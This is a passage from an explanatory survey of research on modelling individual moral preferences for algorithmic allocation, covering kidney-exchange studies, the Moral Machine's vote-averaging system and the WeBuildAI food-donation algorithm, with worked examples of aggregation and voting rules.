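Repeated questions cover only a handful of cases, so both groups of researchers also measured model instability. They fitted a separate preference model to each of a person's sessions and checked how often the models from two sessions chose the same patient across a large set of new pairs. Keswani and colleagues correct the result for agreement that would arise by chance:

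model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, their stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 75%. This small gap is not quite a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each same-person model was fitted to about 60 answers from a single session, while the models used to compare different people drew on all their sessions. With only 60 answers, two fitted models will differ somewhat even if the person's judgements don't change. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a chooser who always followed fixed rules, and its session models agreed on about 88% of pairs. More than half of the apparent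 self-disagreement would therefore have appeared in a perfectly consistent person. The correction for chance in the larger study doesn't remove this effect.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both measures, which left 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. They then trained a small neural network, a model that can learn complicated patterns, on each person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers. This reduced the difference between the two groups to five points, but the pooled model was less accurate than the individual ones for every group.

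Part of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict answers that vary at random. Still, a system built from individual models would represent some people's values much less accurately than others'. It would be least accurate for people who found the choices hardest or considered the most attributes.

### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

Most of the models in this research give each patient a score that is a weighted sum of attributes. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out whether people think this way. Each participant imagined being a community member on a hospital committee, said which attributes should count, and then talked through three choices between patients.

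Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple sum. Three considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Several ignored differences they thought too small, such as two years on the waiting list. Others, who had heard from the interviewers that dialysis patients live five to ten years on average, counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Two participants counted dependants only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely.

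Two of the three choices came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard pairs, including the one between the underweight and the obese patient. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the underweight patient. One did so because ten more years could be enough to see a child reach adulthood, and added that they would not sleep well afterwards. Another thought the patients' advantages cancelled out and chose the one who had waited longer. These two participants would choose different patients if the waiting times were reversed.

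A weighted sum can fail to reproduce a participant's choices between just two patients if the participant applies a threshold. For example, a participant might first consider whether each patient has any dependants, and compare life-years only if both or neither do.

| | Patient C | Patient D | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: dependants | 1 | 0 | C |
| First case: life-years gained | 10 | 12 | |
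| Second case: dependants | 2 | 1 | D |
| Second case: life-years gained | 10 | 12 | |

Suppose the weighted sum gives *d* points per dependant and *y* points per year. In both cases, C's lead over D is *d* − 2*y*. If that number is positive, the model chooses C both times, and if it is negative, the model chooses D both times. She follows a simple rule consistently, but no choice of weights can match her answers, however much data is collected.

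Designers could fix this model by replacing the number of dependants with a yes-or-no attribute. But they would have to know her rule, and the next participant may have a different threshold or none. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* therefore recommends modelling people individually, with formulas that combine decision rules and points. Neural networks can find thresholds without anyone specifying them, but they need many answers and are hard to inspect.

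Models with the wrong form can still predict people's answers fairly well. Boerstler and colleagues used random forests, which combine the predictions of many small decision trees, and matched about 90% of a participant's answers on average. Many randomly generated pairs are presumably easy enough that several different formulas would give the same answer. The form matters most in close cases, which are also where guidance on allocation would be most useful.

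The interviews are also limited evidence about how people choose. Each person discussed only three pairs, and may have described a neater method than the one they used. When the interviewers described five decision strategies, many participants said adding up weights best matched their own, but they could only rank the attributes, not give them numbers. In the larger survey, Keswani and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with those their choices implied. The mismatch was largest among people with the most stable answers, who relied on few attributes but said more were important.

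The form of a model matters beyond its effect on prediction errors if people also care how the model reaches its answers. Some of the 20 interviewed participants did. One worried that an AI would not share their thought process and might rank priorities differently. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. People like these could consider a model illegitimate even if it predicted their judgements correctly, because it reached them in a way unlike their own thinking.

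### When people would rather not choose

A survey that only lets people choose between two patients also hides indecision, a person's refusal or inability to rank them. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this by giving 15 kidney questions to two groups. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could instead "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

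The forced answers cannot be recovered from the free ones by ignoring the coin flips or by counting each as half a vote for each patient. On the question that produced the most coin flips, 22 people chose one patient, five chose the other and 35 flipped. In the forced group, the vote on the same question was 54 to 6.

| Share of votes for the more popular patient | That question | All 15 questions |
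|---|---|---|
| Coin flips ignored | 81% | 89% |
| Coin flips split equally | 64% | 77% |
| Choice forced | 90% | 83% |

McElfresh and colleagues found that the differences over all 15 questions were too large to be due to chance, but their test treated every vote as independent even though each person cast 15. Forcing people to choose seems to do more than make the undecided ones guess.

In one example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Survey participants who have to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most choose a coin flip when the survey allows it. Forcing a choice therefore produces a nearly unanimous preference from a difference that most people think is too small to decide who lives. If a kidney exchange used forced answers to weight patients, one weekly drink would settle every tie between two such patients,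 because even a tiny difference in weights can break a tie. *Who Gets the Kidney?* has since offered language models the same coin-flip option.

Indecision can have several causes, and McElfresh and colleagues wrote a model for each of five. Every model assumes that a person gives each patient an overall rating *u* and has a threshold *λ* that affects when they give up on choosing. The last column shows how many people each model fitted best, out of 106 who had used the coin at least once in a second survey.

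| The person is undecided when | Idea behind it | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings are close | The patients seem equal | 29 |
| The ratings are far apart | None obvious; included for completeness | 11 |
| Both ratings are low | Neither patient seems a good choice | 8 |
| Both ratings are high | Turning either patient down is painful | 22 |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute | The attributes conflict | 0 |

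A neural network fitted another 30 people best, a standard preference model five, and random choice one.

The close-ratings model shows how the calculation works. It gives choosing patient *i* over *j* a score of *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*), choosing *j* the same number with the opposite sign, and flipping a coin a score of *λ*. Then

probability of an answer = *e*^(its score) / the sum of *e*^(score) over all three answers.

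If *i*'s rating is higher by 0.5 and *λ* is 1, the person chooses *i* 33% of the time, *j* 12% and the coin 55%.

McElfresh and colleagues model a forced choice by assuming that a person who would have flipped a coin either thinks again until she favours one patient or picks at random. Overall, she chooses *i* 73% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Either way, the survey would show a modest preference for *i*, but not that she usually didn't want to choose.

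The second survey gave each person 40 random pairs, and the researchers trained each model on half of the answers and tested it on the rest. The results support the claim that people are undecided for different reasons, but they are much weaker evidence about any one person's reason. For a typical participant, the best of the five models gave the true answer a probability of only about 44%, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers, and the others did nearly as well. The neural network fitted the training answers almost perfectly but, for a typical participant, did slightly worse than guessing on the held-back ones, because 20 answers were too few to train it.

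### Choosing the next question

More answers would help, but collecting them takes people's time. A session of 60 pairs in Keswani and colleagues' study took about 22 minutes, and many random pairs add little information because the choice between the two patients is obvious. Active learning can get more from each answer by using an algorithm to choose the next question where the model's uncertainty is greatest.

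Suppose researchers want to know how many extra life-years would outweigh one dependant for a particular person, and assume the number is between 0 and 16. The algorithm starts with a choice between a patient who has a dependant and one who has none but would gain eight more years of life. If she prefers the patient with the dependant, it moves to a gap of 12 years, and otherwise to four. Four answers narrow the range to one year, whereas random questions would usually need many more.

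This efficiency depends on reliable answers. Boerstler and colleagues note that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but that answers to these cases are also the least stable. Active learning selects more of these cases. An unstable answer near the switching point causes only a small error. If a person's true switching point is seven years and she hesitates at eight, the search can end between eight and nine. But if her true switching point is three and she answers the first question carelessly, the search can end in the same place without rechecking that answer. Designers can allow for errors and repeat some questions, though this gives up some of the time saved.

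Repeating questions cannot fix a model of the wrong form. For the participant who cares only whether a patient has dependants, not how many, the algorithm might learn from questions about one dependant against none and treat two against one as settled. Nothing would then prompt it to ask the question that would expose the mistake, which a random generator would eventually produce. Active learning can also go wrong if a person is still making up her mind, because her early answers determine the later questions, and the rest of the survey may refine the model of a view she has already given up.

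### Noise or a change of mind

Developers should average out unstable answers if they are noise, but use the person's later view if the change reflects moral learning. The standard measure of response instability cannot distinguish the two. Someone who chooses patient A seven times and then B three times is rated 30% unstable, and so is someone whose three choices of B are scattered at random among seven choices of A. Averaging gives A for both, which is wrong for the first person if she changed her mind after thinking it over.

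Careless clicking is unlikely to be the main cause of this instability. When Boerstler and colleagues' participants chose between the underweight and the obese patient, they took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that departed from their usual choice, and 9.1 seconds over the rest. Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable on pairs that were difficult for them personally, and when their choices depended on many attributes. They conclude that instability is not just random noise.

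The link between wavering and difficulty is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The Bradley-Terry model, which treats answers as partly random, also predicts that people will waver most when two patients have similar scores. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty with weights fitted to each person's own answers, and noisy answers tend to shrink such weights, which makes every pair look closer than it is.

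Checking whether instability grows over time is a better test, because random noise should be no worse after a week than after a day. Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12. For people who were unstable on both measures, the neural network's errors also increased with the number of questions since its training in three of four tests. Some people's priorities therefore seem to drift, though the effect is small over two weeks and these studies followed nobody for longer.

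Participants with stable answers came to rely more on their most important attribute from one session to the next. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues say that developers should follow this drift in the first case and might ignore it in the second, but a record of choices looks the same in both.

The interviews contain clearer examples of learning. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions as they explained them. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then decided that they might indicate the quality of life after a transplant. This participant changed their answer for a reason, not at random. Whether such later judgements deserve more weight than first reactions is a separate question, and the reflection test depends on the answer.

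Boerstler and colleagues raise a third possibility, that someone whose values are stable may still choose different patients on different days because she is indifferent between them. They add that the patients will not be indifferent, so a system that helps to allocate kidneys should detect such cases and not treat one day's choice as a preference.

### Proposed remedies

When decisions are grave and the questions difficult, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people the same question on different days. They say that policies on these decisions should not rest on studies that never checked whether people's answers changed. McElfresh and colleagues want surveys to let people decline to choose. Neither change requires new technology, but participants drop out over repeated sessions. Only 132 of the 1,410 people in the larger study completed all five sessions with valid answers.

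Developers could also change how they train models. Some existing methods give recent answers more weight, which helps when people have really changed their minds, while others allow for random errors. Using the wrong one could do harm. If people get tired as they answer, for example, a method that favours recent answers will give more weight to the tired ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. They also suggest showing people where they have contradicted themselves.

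*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* also proposes asking people to fill in a missing value that would make two patients equal, such as the number of life-years that would balance one dependant. This would locate a person's turning point directly, but economists have found that people can express different preferences when they fill in a value than when they choose between two options. The interviewers also see promise in citizens' assemblies, where selected members of the public discuss a policy and try to agree on it. Because interviews cost more than surveys, the interviewers suggest adding short discussions to surveys to learn more about each participant.

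## The Moral Machine: automating a vote of 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Far more people took part than in any of the kidney surveys. Computer scientists then used 18 million of the answers to build a system that could choose between two groups of victims in a fraction of a second. Their method of combining the values of 1.3 million people can leave a large minority with little or no influence.

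### The dilemmas

Every dilemma on the site showed a car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of characters and spared another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. A group had one to five members from a cast of 20, which included a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. The members could be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possibilities.

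The scarce good in these cases is safety. Crashes with only two fatal outcomes may be very rare, but Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Machine experiment* that self-driving cars will also have to divide risk between road users when harm is only possible. For instance, a car that leaves more room for a cyclist may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic, which lowers the cyclist's risk and raises everyone else's. The website instead made the deaths and every character's identity certain. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they had to simplify to keep the project manageable.

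### What the players chose

The site recorded 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, averaged over everything else that varied. They had much weaker preferences for sparing women, sparing pedestrians and letting the car stay on course.

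Almost half a million players also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, for example, but both groups favoured them.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women.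 Players in countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

Awad and colleagues wanted to inform policy-makers, but they write that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) went further in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which used data from the same website. They argued that, since ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, a machine could choose what society would vote for. Their system is meant for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law gives no answer.

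### One vector per person

The researchers started with 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 attributes: the number of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. They then fitted a separate preference model to each person's answers. Each model was again a weighted sum of attributes, defined by a list of 23 weights, called a vector.

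Suppose a woman gives 0.6 points for every person spared, another 0.3 if that person is a child, and −0.2 if the group was crossing illegally. An outcome that spares three adults who were crossing illegally scores 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. An outcome that spares one child in the car scores 0.9. The model allows for some randomness in her answers by assuming that

probability of choosing *x* over *z* = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*),

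where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The difference here is 0.7, so the model predicts that she will spare the three adults about 76% of the time. The computer looks for the weights that make her actual answers most likely.

People gave about 14 answers on average, which is fewer than the number of weights, so many different weight vectors will usually fit one person's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models.

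### The average and the vote

There is no time to run 1.3 million models before a crash, so the researchers averaged all the vectors in advance, weight by weight, into a single summary vector. When a dilemma arises, the system uses this vector to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

This looks like arithmetic and not like voting, so Noothigattu and colleagues had to show that the two are connected. Voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, and choosing a rule is itself a value judgement. The researchers prove that the choice of rule doesn't matter here, using a property they call swap-dominance. Outcome *a* swap-dominates outcome *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. In this invented election with 100 voters, *a* swap-dominates *b*:

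| Ranking with *a* above *b* | Voters | Same ranking, *a* and *b* exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 30 | *b*, *a*, *c* | 20 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 15 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 10 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 15 | *c*, *b*, *a* | 10 |

If a voting rule treats all outcomes alike, and gaining support never hurts an outcome, then the rule cannot choose *b* here without also choosing *a*. If it did, the extra voters in each row (ten, five and five) could swap *a* and *b* on their ballots. This could only help *b* and hurt *a*, so *b* would still win and *a* would still lose. But the new election would be the old one with the names *a* and *b* swapped, so the rule would have to choose *a*, contradicting the earlier result that *a* loses.

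The summary model treats the score of every outcome as equally uncertain, so an outcome with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. All the common voting rules would therefore place the highest-scoring outcome first or tied for first, so the system can choose it without counting votes.

However, the proof applies to an imaginary electorate described by the summary vector, not to the 1.3 million people. Averaging merges their disagreements before any voting rule is applied. Suppose that 60% of people give a weight of 1 to sparing pedestrians over passengers and 40% give it a weight of −2. The average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so in an otherwise equal case the car spares the passengers, but a vote among the individual models would favour the pedestrians by about 51% to 49%. In this kind of model, a larger weight means more consistent answers, so averaging gives consistent people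 more influence than hesitant ones.

### What the accuracy figures measure

To test how often the shortcut changes the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary vector's choice in 3,000 dilemmas with the winner of a vote among the individual models. The vote used the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The two choices matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two possible outcomes and in 95.1% of those with ten.

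These figures show that errors like the one above are rare in the Moral Machine data. They don't show that the system agrees with people, because both sides of the comparison come from the fitted models. If the models misrepresent the players, the vote and the shortcut will both be wrong, even when they match. The researchers say they could not test this part of the system on the real data, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas. The 98.2% is therefore not a result on the prediction test or, strictly, on the agreement test.

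The researchers tested the fitting step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten attributes and 30 answers per voter, the fitted models produced the right winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 answers. With 20 attributes and 30 answers, the figure was 74.6%. The real players had more attributes to weigh and gave half as many answers. But errors partly cancel out in a larger electorate, and doubling the number of simulated voters raised the 84.3% figure to 89.3%.

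### How a minority loses

Averaging causes a different problem when people's values conflict. Suppose that everyone agrees on everything except whether to protect pedestrians or passengers. A 60% majority gives the outcome that spares pedestrians one extra point, and a 40% minority takes one point away. The average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If the two possible outcomes in each of 100 crashes differ only in this attribute, the one that spares the pedestrians scores 0.2 higher every time. The majority's preference therefore decides all 100 crashes rather than 60, and the minority's votes change none of the outcomes.

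The minority does have some influence when other attributes also differ. Suppose everyone also gives half a point for each life, and the car can save either one pedestrian or two passengers. The majority would save the pedestrian, because one point outweighs the half point for the extra life. But the pedestrian gets only 0.2 points on average, so the car saves the two passengers, as the minority wants.

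Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often this happens. They assume two groups whose members all think alike, vectors of equal length, and dilemmas that vary evenly in every direction. Then

minority's share of disputes won = angle between the average and the majority's vector / angle between the two groups' vectors.

Take a 60% majority that cares only about the number of lives, with the vector (1, 0), and a 40% minority that cares only about sparing pedestrians, with the vector (0, 1). The two vectors are 90 degrees apart, which means that the groups disagree in half of all dilemmas. The average is (0.6, 0.4), which is 33.7 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins 33.7 / 90, or 37%, of the disputes. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

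| Dilemmas in which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 67% | 34% | 12% |
| 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 94% | 11% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population. The shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most, which is when a fair compromise would matter most to the minority, but it is tiny for groups that disagree in a third of cases. Awad and colleagues found that no demographic group reversed any preference, which suggests that men and women, or rich and poor, are not close to being opposites. This finding gives little evidence about opposed camps that cut across those groups.

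Proportional influence is also a demanding standard, and ordinary majority rule doesn't meet it. If the two groups voted on each crash separately, the 60% would win every dispute in every row of the table. Averaging is better for a permanent minority than majority rule, provided that everyone answers honestly.

### Strategic answers and random draws

People who know how the system works may do better by misreporting their values. In the example with lives and pedestrians, the majority can pretend to want pedestrians to be hit by reporting the vector (0.75, −0.67). The average of this and the minority's honest vector is (0.45, 0) after rounding. This points in the same direction as the majority's true values, so the majority now wins every dispute.

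The minority can also misreport its values. If the majority is honest, the minority can raise the share of disputes it wins from 37% to 46% by reporting (−0.67, 0.75), as if it wanted fewer lives saved. But Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can cancel any report the minority makes. When a stable pair of reports exists, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its own, the majority wins 100% of the disputes. No stable pair exists if the groups are close in size and have almost opposite values. For a 40% minority, this happens once the groups disagree in more than about 77% of dilemmas.

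Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group could report strategically without conspiring. They would only need to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. The Moral Machine did show players how their priorities compared with the average. But players could only answer questions about crashes, not submit any vector they liked as the theory allows, and they had no reason to think a car would follow their answers. Strategic reporting is a danger for a system that people know will be used, but there is no evidence that it distorted this data.

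Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove an individual's incentive to lie. But if there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the medians are the larger group's weights, so the smaller group loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Following one randomly drawn person avoids both problems. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report only matters if it is drawn, and then it decides everything. A 40% minority also has a 40% chance that one of its members is drawn. But economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. If a manufacturer draws one person for all its cars, the minority gets either everything or nothing. If each car draws again at each crash, the minority wins about 40% of disputes over time, but two identical crashes can kill different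 people. Freedman's random draws of weights in a kidney exchange can also give identical cases different outcomes.

### Objections to the data

Even a perfect method of aggregation would need suitable answers, and the players were not a representative sample of any country because they chose to take part in an online game. Awad and colleagues reply that recruiting representative samples in so many countries would have been close to impossible, and that their results fit known cultural and economic differences. They also argue that the players probably resemble the technically minded people who will buy self-driving cars first. That is a weak defence of using the answers to decide who dies, because pedestrians who never buy such a car will share the road with it. Awad and colleagues accept that policy-makers should not treat the data as the final word. The number of players per country also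 ranged from 101 to 448,125 among the 130 countries they compared, so a simple average over players would give one country more than 4,000 times the influence of another.

Players may also have answered quickly and without much information. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of the resulting noise cancels out when the system combines many people's preferences. The kidney studies suggest that this works only if the errors are random and don't affect one side more than the other.

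The site also gave players no way to say that a characteristic should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked roughly 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. Half had to choose between groups, and 87.7% of them would save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did. In another of their studies, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

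In their published reply, the Moral Machine researchers object that the wording made the third option more attractive, because only the first two mentioned killing. When Bigman and Gray changed the third option to mention killing, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% of people still wanted cars to ignore gender. The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each characteristic, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but most players favoured the young. The status settings contradicted the players' own choices in the dilemmas, which had favoured high-status characters.

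The slider results may also be biased, because each slider started at the site's estimate of the player's preference, which could have influenced where the player left it. Even so, both methods suggest that people would reject some of the preferences a model learns from their forced choices. A system that used those preferences would do badly on the reflection test.

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed a ban on distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which would also rule out some of the attributes used here. Awad and colleagues answer that policy-makers are free to ignore the public's preference for children, but should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash when a car kills a child. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should help to decide who lives. They suggest adding legal and ethical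 principles over time and using the vote only where the principles give no answer. The German rule would leave little of their current model, since 20 of its 23 attributes are counts of character types and one of the other three is the total number of characters, with dogs counted the same as people.

### Later uses of the method

Researchers have since changed each stage of the method. In 2018, Kim and colleagues addressed the shortage of answers by assuming that individual weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, this predicted players' choices more accurately. In 2019, Wang and colleagues adapted the algorithms to protect voters' privacy, and in 2020, Kemmer and colleagues compared averaging with other ways of combining crowdsourced judgements. Pugnetti and Schläpfer put the same questions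 to Swiss vehicle customers and found preferences unlike those of other countries, a further reason to doubt a single worldwide average.

Research on allocation has still modeled each person separately, but it has not always averaged the models. Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, for example, did not combine its individual models into a policy. Some of the researchers behind the voting system also worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh. The voters there were a few dozen people who knew the charity's work, and many of them answered up to 100 questions each.

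## Food donations in Pittsburgh: a model of each stakeholder and a vote among the models

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh that collects food which shops and other businesses can no longer sell. When a donor calls, a dispatcher at the charity chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. By 2018 a dispatcher might have to place more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save the dispatchers' time and spread the food more fairly.

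*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a food-allocation algorithm that the researchers built over about a year with the people it would affect. The main conflict was between efficiency, meaning short trips from donor to recipient, and equity, meaning more food for recipients in greater need. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips favour organisations there, while longer trips are more work for the volunteers. No single decision matters as much as allocating a kidney, but over time the decisions affect how much food each neighbourhood gets.

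Lee and colleagues kept a separate model of each stakeholder and had the models vote on every donation. They didn't need to average everyone's weights in advance, because a food charity can take a few seconds over each decision and has far fewer people to consult than the Moral Machine system had.

### Who took part and what they weighed

The researchers recruited 23 participants from four groups: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. They counted a couple who volunteered together as one participant. Everyone except the employees had answered an email from the charity. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree.

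The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know where the food comes from and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them.

The attributes came from earlier interviews with donors, volunteers and others, which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had carried out at the charity. The researchers kept those that people mentioned most often and for which they had reliable data:

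- the travel time between donor and recipient;
- the number of clients the organisation serves each month;
- the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood;
- the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation, and its total over the past three months;
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat.

The researchers left out organisations' addresses and types, which might have led participants to guess the clients' race, sex or age. The three neighbourhood figures are only proxies for the clients' circumstances, since an organisation in a rich area may serve poor people.

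### Building a model and checking it

In the first session, each participant made 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons between randomly generated organisations while thinking aloud. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the attributes to the answers, much as in the Moral Machine models. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both large and small ones, which a weighted sum can't represent. More flexible formulas predicted the answers slightly less well, probably because there were too few answers to fit them.

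In the second session, each participant wrote a rule that gave points to each attribute, tried it on a few comparisons and adjusted it. One volunteer had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, and decided while writing the rule that size should not count. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

Fifteen participants stayed for the third session. Before it, they answered 50 new comparisons, which neither model had used. A researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labelled X and Y to hide which was which, and went through every comparison on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model to vote for them and five chose their written rule. The other eight had dropped out, mostly after the first session, but their learned models were still included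 in the vote. As a result, four of the six donors never checked the models that represented them.

Lee and colleagues report results for 14 people. On the 50 new comparisons, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of participants' answers, and the written rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. Some of the errors may reflect inconsistency in the participants' own answers. The study did not measure this separately, but the researchers noticed that accuracy was low for people who said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

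Participants did not always choose the more accurate model. For the director of a shelter and food pantry, a learned model matched 90% of his answers and a rule matched 76%. He chose the rule because he thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. The learned model did better on the prediction test, but his rejection of it after thinking about both counts against it on the reflection test.

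By contrast, one employee's written rule put poverty and income first, while her learned model gave more weight to travel time. She found the rule appealing as an ideal, but chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Many participants said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, and one called writing rules "robotic". The two methods may have brought out different values in the same person. However, many people had finished their learned model most recently, which makes their choice between the two harder to interpret.

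### The vote

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The system combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count. With *m* organisations, each model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The organisation with the most total points ranks first.

Suppose there are three organisations: a shelter five minutes from the donor, a pantry 15 minutes away in a poorer area, and a youth centre 35 minutes away in the poorest area. Five models rank them:

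| Model | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Shelter | Pantry | Youth centre | 1 | 46 |
| First recipient organisation | Pantry | Youth centre | Shelter | 1 | 12 |
| Second recipient organisation | Youth centre | Pantry | Shelter | 1 | 12 |
| Volunteer | Shelter | Pantry | Youth centre | 1 | 19 |
| Donor | Pantry | Shelter | Youth centre | 1 | 11 |

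If every model has one vote, the pantry gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 points, the shelter 5 and the youth centre 3, so the food goes to the pantry. With the weighted votes in the last column, the shelter gets 2 × 46 + 2 × 19 + 11 = 141 points, the pantry 123 and the youth centre 36, so the food goes to the shelter, although the rankings are the same. If the other groups keep their relative sizes, the shelter wins whenever the employee has more than about 34% of the votes.

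The weighted column uses the real shares for each group, which are the averages of what participants proposed in a workshop and in interviews: 46% for the charity's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. Thirteen of the 15 gave the staff the most, because staff run the service and see all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least, because their part ends once the food leaves the building.

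Each group's votes are split evenly among its members, so each of the three staff members has about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation has three. If all 23 people had counted equally, the staff would have had 13% of the votes instead of 46%. The staff tended to put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on anything else, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly over everything except size. Giving the staff a larger share of the votes therefore moved the algorithm towards their view of the balance between efficiency and need.

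The vote produces a short list of the 12 organisations with the most points, and the dispatcher makes the decision. For each organisation, the dispatcher's screen shows its score, its average rank in each group and any attribute on which it is in the top 10%. Almost all the participants were glad that a person would decide, since a dispatcher may know things that no database contains, such as who makes peach pies. The list often left out every group's first choice, because an organisation that everyone ranks fairly high can score higher than one that a single group ranks first. Seven participants asked to see the first choices too.

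### Why the researchers chose the Borda count

A model that is sometimes wrong about its owner may cast a different vote from the one the owner would have cast. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for a voting rule whose results would survive such errors. They treat each model's ranking as a noisy copy of its owner's true ranking and assume that

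probability of a ranking = *φ*^(number of pairs in the wrong order) / *Z*,

where *φ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the noise, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two organisations that are next to each other in the true ranking come out in the right order with probability 1 / (1 + *φ*), which is 80% when *φ* is 0.25. Organisations that are far apart in the true ranking rarely change places.

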